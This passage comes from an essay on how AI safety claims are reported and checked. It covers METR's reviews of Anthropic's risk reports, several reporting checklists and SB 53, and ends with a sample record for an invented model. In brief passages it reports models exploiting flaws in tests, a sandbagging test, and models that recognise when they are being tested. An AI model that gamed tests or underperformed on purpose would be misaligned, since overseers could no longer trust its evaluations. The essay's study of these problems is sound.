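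METR is more independent but not completely so. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but Scripps News notes that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. Bank examiners in the United States work under much stricter rules. Developers also mostly choose their own reviewers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

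Even a fully independent reviewer has to take some answers on trust. In the pilot, METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It said it had assumed good faith in many places, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. METR's agreement that the risk was very low therefore depended on Anthropic's answers being honest and correct.

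The table compares METR's access in four of the reviews with Anthropic's control over what it published.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, draft internal audit, written answers and one interview | Check before publication, which METR understood to be for confidential details | No changes |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review and other nonpublic material | Redactions and a veto | Neither used |
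| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redactions and a veto | No redactions, minor changes after comments |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redactions | METR described those that mattered to its conclusions |

Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who hope for access next year may soften their wording without being asked, though there is no evidence that METR did. A veto can also bias the public record, as unpublished studies do, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. Anthropic reduced this problem in the May review by letting METR say publicly that it was working on one, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

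Redactions matter less when an outsider can read the redacted text. In the pilot, METR saw every redacted passage and considered the cuts reasonable. Of the redacted details, only those about computing power and the differences between models affected its conclusions, and Anthropic added a public summary of them at METR's request. Critics were less satisfied with the heavier redactions in METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

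Changing a draft before publication isn't always a problem, because reviewers make mistakes and a company should be able to correct them. Changes are harmful mainly when readers can't see them, and METR mostly solves this by publishing reviews of both versions.

Anthropic changed its terms for outside reviewers in October 2026, shortly after Reuters reported that it and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Reviewers in the lowest tier look into narrow questions and need approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which reviewers may dispute in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have this access, with company laptops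 and desks, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

### The case for auditing from inside

The top tier makes METR's reviewers more like internal auditors, which suggests how much outsiders miss without inside access. An employee can look up how a team trained a model, ask the person who ran an experiment, and notice that a result is missing, while an outsider has to know what to ask for. METR found the problem with training pressure because its checklist happened to include the right item. In the pilot, Anthropic's technical staff could also read the redacted passages, so a false statement there would have had to go unnoticed by many people who knew the facts.

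Internal auditors are also faster. The internal team had drafted its audit soon after METR began work on the pilot, and METR's review took another two months. METR started on the automated research section in March 2026 and published in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. When a company must decide within a week whether to release a model, an audit by its own staff may be the only one ready in time.

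An audit can change what a company does as well as what it says. Bowman and colleagues credit the pilot with substantial changes to their account of how sabotage might happen. The pilot also supported training changes that should make it easier to tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

An internal audit alone is not convincing to outsiders, but it is more useful to them when an external reviewer can read it, as METR did. The reviewer can then start with the points that worried the company's own staff. Publishing the audit under the auditors' names also helps, since it puts their own reputations at stake.

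In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much trust an outside audit deserves. At Level 1, the auditor examines a system over a limited period and still relies on the company for much of the information. At Level 4, checking is continuous and should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. By METR's own account of its methods, the pilot belongs near the bottom. Employee-like access ought to allow a higher level of assurance, but six people working inside one company are still far from providing Level 4 assurance.

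Stating the level of review alongside the verdict would help readers. "METR agrees that the risk is low" could describe either the lightweight October review or the November one, which drew on extensive internal data and deserves more weight.

### What other developers publish

When Anthropic released the pilot, it knew of no complete argument of this kind from another leading developer. Most comparable public material about other companies comes from outside reviewers. METR had used a similar checklist of assumptions with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025.

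The broadest exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assesses whether AI agents that these companies use internally might start operating without permission or oversight. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies withheld information important to its conclusions. Readers can use the report to compare several developers, but it is METR's own assessment of risk. Unlike the pilot, it doesn't include a company's full argument alongside objections from that company's employees.

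## Standards for reporting claims, limits and verdicts

METR can ask a company for details missing from its report, but most readers have only the report. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing about the tests. Several groups have listed the facts that authors should publish with a result. Some lists cover only the test, while others also cover what the author concluded and who checked it.

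### Recording what was tested

Gringras and Salahshoor found that about half of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about AI in general. They then proposed VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a named model on an applied task.

| Subject | What the author states |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version<br>2. Provider and means of access<br>3. Dates of testing |
| The comparison | 4. The model's tier within its family (such as "mini") and the reason for choosing it<br>5. Whether the claim is about leading models, models in common use or only this tier<br>6. What the model was compared with |
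| The settings | 7. Whether reasoning mode was on<br>8. How much reasoning the model could do<br>9. Tools and search<br>10. Scaffold and number of turns<br>11. Prompting method |
| The results | 12. Sampling settings and runs per question<br>13. Whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with any caveats |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. Meeting all three would take about two sentences. Under item 5, researchers who test GPT-5.4 mini could present their result as a finding about models in common use, but not about the best models available.

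The full VERSIO-AI specification has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that lack the version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The version and date seem better grounds for automatic rejection, because an editor can see at once whether a paper gives a date but could easily disagree with an author about item 5.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators first state which kind of claim their test is meant to support. A claim about what a model can do requires the strongest set-up a capable user would plausibly have. A comparison between models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. A claim that a safeguard works requires the strongest attack the assumed attacker could mount.

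A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens (the word fragments a model processes) the test allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested cyberattack skills, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to call a score a lower bound when performance is still rising like this.

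OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how they checked for misleading results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR staff read the model's work, they found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo reported both findings, which gave readers a reason to be cautious about the good result.

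The playbook doesn't cover claims about misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats tests of misalignment as proxies for behaviour in situations that nobody can test exhaustively. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what most people would expect. Authors therefore shouldn't assume that a model's awareness of being tested always makes it look safer.

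Anthropic's recommendations are about how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Ryan reports that the company prioritises defining what will be measured before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends counting how often a model refuses harmless requests. This would be a useful and easy addition to M's test, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the 40 harmful requests.

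Government guidance is less complete. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for running automated tests of language models. The draft recommends defining objectives first and then choosing benchmarks that meet them. NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version, but the statistics in its other report, AI 800-3, apply regardless. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published its own best practices and referred readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing agents. The NAAIMES document doesn't cover refusal tests, such as M's, or the interpretation of results, although a correct score can easily lead to a wrong claim.

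### What result would have changed the conclusion

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it covers interpretation of the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives because a test graded by people calls for different details from one graded by a model.

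Most of STREAM's criteria concern the threat, the questions, the grading, elicitation, the scores and how people do on the same test. Under the rest, a developer should state what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong and whether it had registered this in advance. It should also state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

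Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, even partly. The reporting on any single test scored much lower than this combined result.

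| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Readers can misjudge a score when a report leaves out details about the test. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up on the easier version. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI could have warned readers that its version might be too easy to separate the two models.

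Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

None of the three reports specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. More than a year later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized a new Anthropic system card for the same omission. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have meant that it had.

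Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were grading other people's work against their own idea of a good report. They reduced this problem by recording their reasons and inviting the companies to object. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critic who didn't help write STREAM reached a similar conclusion about missing explanations. But three reports from 2025 are a small sample, and current reports may be better.

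### Who checked the claim and how long the result lasts

If M's developer had paid the tester and could have stopped publication, none of VERSIO-AI's 13 items would reveal it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for such facts. Auditors would report their expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

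Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. All gave at least a general account of the tests, but few gave the context:

- 12 described the auditors' expertise.
- 7 specified the access, computing power or time the auditors had.
- 3 covered how the organisation chose its auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these were mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison.
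- None said what would make the results obsolete.

A result might become obsolete if the developer trains the model further, changes a safeguard or starts selling the model for a new purpose. METR could have helped readers of its trial with software developers by writing that the 19% slowdown would need rechecking once a new generation of coding tools came out. Citing that figure alone in papers from late 2026 would then have been harder to justify.

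METR's later reviews are good models in other respects. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review with their names and the date, then described what they had read and what control Anthropic had over publication, so readers reach the verdict already knowing how much checking took place.

### A claim that shrinks with its evidence

Under all these standards, an author who discloses very little can still make a very strong claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues want to change that at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their proposal has four steps:

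1. Authors say whether their paper makes a frontier AI safety claim. A paper that reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, counts whatever the result.
2. Authors list each safety claim in a claim inventory, with its scope, its main uncertainties and the materials that somebody would need to check it. The scope includes the version of the model, whether the test was offline or in real use, and which safeguards and other components were running.
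3. Authors assign each claim to one of three disclosure tiers, and justify in writing any choice other than full publication.
4. Reviewers check whether the tier is reasonable and whether the wording of the claim fits it.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
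| 2. Controlled | Publication is risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Full access for the reviewers, and a public summary | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the rule behind the last column "right-scaling". If no outsider can inspect the evidence, authors can still mention the result, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe enough to release.

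Suppose one of the four topics M was tested on is nerve agents. The tester could publish the other 30 requests and show the ten about nerve agents to a confidential reviewer, and the claim would keep most of its credibility. If the developer let nobody see any of the requests, it could write, "We report that M refused 38 of 40 requests, which no outsider has read." It couldn't add that M is ready for release, because that claim would be unsupported for anyone outside the company.

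Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper. Its main claim, that a model is below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, goes to confidential reviewers. Anyone can check the second claim, which is about refusals on a public set of prompts. The third claim, that 90 days of real use passed without an escalating incident, counts only as context because outsiders can't check it. The reviewers accept the main claim within its scope, but note that the automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample. At that rate it would have misgraded about 190 of the 2,400 replies, which could matter a great deal if the model was close to the threshold.

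Anthropic does something similar to an inventory in its August risk report, which divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. The third claim is that severe misalignment of one kind, unknown to the company and present across many situations, is "very unlikely". The report supports it with four subclaims that use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can together make a strong one if they are independent, but a single flaw could weaken more than one of them. One possible flaw, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Numbering the claims makes this kind of weakness easier to find.

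None of the five checklists covers everything a reader would need to interpret a claim and its later verdict.

| Standard | Does the author state what would refute the claim? | Who checked it? | When does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes | Only where the developer withholds details | No |
| Audit Cards | No | Yes, with payment and conflicts of interest | Yes |
| VERSIO-AI | No | No | No, but the test date is included |
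| OpenAI's playbook | No | No | No |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | No | Yes, for Tier 2 claims | No |

### What authors of small medical trials may conclude

Medicine has a reporting standard for small studies. In 2016, Sandra Eldridge and colleagues extended CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, to cover pilot and feasibility trials. A pilot trial is a small trial run to find out whether and how to run a larger one. It might test whether enough patients agree to join and whether they keep taking the pills.

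Under the extension, authors should not use a pilot trial to conclude that a treatment works. They may report the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, but should avoid significance tests of effectiveness because a pilot trial has too few patients for them. A significant result is probably exaggerated, for the reasons Gelman and Carlin gave, and a nonsignificant one may lead researchers to drop a useful treatment. Authors should call the study a pilot or feasibility trial in the title, explain how they chose the number of patients, and report any criteria they set in advance for going ahead with the main trial.

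M's tester could treat the 40 requests the same way. They are enough to show whether two graders agree about what counts as a refusal, and to give a rough idea of whether M's behavior varies by topic. The tester might decide in advance to go ahead with 40 topics if the graders agree on at least 36 of the 40 replies. The title could then be "A pilot test of refusals in Model M", and the paper wouldn't claim that M refuses harmful requests in general.

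The comparison with medical pilot trials is limited because a pilot is supposed to lead to a larger trial, while many small AI studies are the only test anyone will run before the developer replaces the model. Barring any conclusions from these studies would waste their evidence. The medical rule applies best to claims about how often a model misbehaves or how much a safeguard helps, and less well to studies like the blackmail experiments, which test whether something can happen at all.

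### Whether the rules change what people report

Checklists could turn into box-ticking. In the invented paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues, for example, one inventory entry includes a tier, a sample and a confidence interval, but says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase.

The best evidence on whether reporting guidelines work comes from medicine and biology. In 2012 Lucy Turner and colleagues published a Cochrane review of studies covering more than 16,000 randomised trials. They compared journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guideline with journals that didn't, using 27 measures of complete reporting. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Careful journals may also be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the guideline may not explain all of the difference.

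Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues avoided that problem in 2019 with a randomised trial at the journal PLOS ONE. They assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the usual process or to one that required authors to submit a completed checklist. No published paper in either group met the whole guideline. Reporting improved on only one item. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions rose from 52% to 74%.

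A checklist at the Nature journals did somewhat better. None of the sampled animal studies published before it reported all four of the main safeguards against bias, such as random assignment. About 16% of those published afterwards did, while similar papers from other publishers barely changed. A likely reason for the better result is that Nature's staff checked the answers, whereas PLOS ONE only asked for the form, though this wasn't a randomised trial.

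The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with public code rose from about half to about three-quarters in a year. But the conference also began explicitly encouraging authors to submit code that year, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that AI companies' reports on dangerous capabilities were becoming more detailed. But the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the latest edition. The index covers many subjects besides safety tests, so both could be true.

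A reporting form is worth requiring only if somebody reads it. Reviewers could start with entries that are hard to fill in without thinking, such as what result would refute the claim, because an author who can't answer that probably hasn't decided what the claim is.

### The cost to small groups

Staufer and colleagues concede that their form takes time that small organisations may not have, and could take effort away from the audit itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors could answer their first question in minutes, but that a full inventory might take several hours. Confidential review takes much longer, at 40 to 60 hours of experts' time for each paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore begin by reviewing no more than five papers a year, with government institutes and other bodies that already handle secret material hosting the reviews.

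Several hours on reporting is a lot for a student with one small experiment, but the most useful entries take almost no time. The person who tested M already knows the model version, the date, the number of requests and who paid for the test, and only needs to write them down. Larger claims should also take more effort to report. A student who writes "M refused 38 of these 40 requests" has much less to justify than a developer who uses the same test to support a release.

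Large companies could avoid the conference by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the credibility of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but companies publish system cards and risk reports without peer review, and these contain many of the most influential safety claims. For these documents, pressure would have to come from customers, governments or outside evaluators.

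### Secret tests and gamed tiers

Publishing a test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. Most of the standards allow for this. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a detail if an independent organisation sees it and says so in the report. The developer can also publish an example question with the name of the virus removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting METR and others see private information and publish conclusions from it. But Anthropic also says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive material, such as details of computing power and training. That is a weaker reason for secrecy, because publishing this material would cost the company money rather than endanger the public.

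A company might have excellent evidence about a weapon, but if no outsider has permission to see that evidence, right-scaling would stop the company from using it in a NeurIPS paper to justify a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this drawback. Their rule limits what readers can reasonably believe on the company's word, and it doesn't imply that the company is wrong. If the company arranged for even one qualified person to read the evidence, the claim would move up a tier.

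Authors might choose a more secret tier than a test needs, so that fewer people can find its faults. Reviewers could move such a claim to a more public tier. If the authors refused, the paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. NeurIPS could reject a paper if its authors had asked for confidential review without a good-faith reason. The conference would choose the confidential reviewers, so that authors couldn't pick lenient ones.

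The harder problem is finding reviewers who know enough about dangerous capabilities and don't depend on the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had recently received funding from the authors' organisation. These rules cover funding and past collaboration, but not a reviewer's need for access to a company's models. The form should therefore record who paid the reviewers and who gave them access.

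### False statements under California law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some false safety claims unlawful. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

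The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. An exaggerated claim about how well a model refuses to write insults wouldn't be a claim about catastrophic risk.

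The rule also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake based on a small study could therefore be lawful. A claim would be harder to call reasonable if the developer knew that the model had trained on the test questions and didn't disclose it. A dated record of what the developer knew would help a court decide, and could count for or against the developer.

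SB 53 lets developers redact required disclosures for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike right-scaling, these rules don't require developers to weaken a claim when they withhold the evidence for it.

### A full record for the 40 requests

M's tester could combine the useful parts of these standards on a single page. The page would state which result would refute the claim, as in STREAM; the auditor's details and the expiry condition, as in Audit Cards; and the exact version, as in VERSIO-AI. The verdict needs a separate entry because somebody adds it later. METR's grid is the closest existing model for that entry.

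The record uses the same 83% threshold as before to judge the claim about the four topics. Out of 200 new requests, 155 or fewer refusals would refute the claim, 177 or more would support it, and 156 to 176 would be inconclusive. The tester publishes these numbers before anyone runs the check. M is invented, as are the names, dates and version number.

| Entry | Record for Model M |
|---|---|
| Headline | M refused 38 of 40 harmful requests on four topics, each sent once in English. |
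| Claim | M refuses about 95% of English requests on these four topics. |
| Interval | 83% to 99%, for new wordings on the same topics. |
| Scope | Version M-2.1 with its normal safeguards, single messages, no tools. Tested on September 21, 2026. |
| Grading | Two people read every reply and agreed on all 40. |
| Harmless requests | M also refused 3 of 40 harmless requests on the same topics (interval 3% to 20%). |
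| Decisive caveats | The requests were ten wordings on each topic, so they say little about other topics. Across all harmful topics, the refusal rate could be as low as 59%. We didn't test long conversations or deliberate attacks, and expect M to refuse less often in both. |
| What would refute it | 155 or fewer refusals of 200 new English wordings on the same topics, with the same version and settings. |
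| Access to evidence | 30 requests and replies are public. The ten on nerve agents are available to approved reviewers. |
| Who tested and paid | Employees of M's developer, at its expense. |
| When it lapses | When the developer retrains M or changes its safeguards. |
| Verdict | **Supported**, December 1, 2026. Auditor: Megan Rees, an independent researcher. Rees read all 40 original replies, wrote 200 new English requests and found that M refused 184 (interval 87% to 95%). The developer provided free access to M but had no veto over the result. |
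| Finding outside the scope | M refused only 80 of the same 200 requests in Welsh. This doesn't change the verdict on the English claim, but nobody should use that claim to justify selling M to Welsh speakers. |
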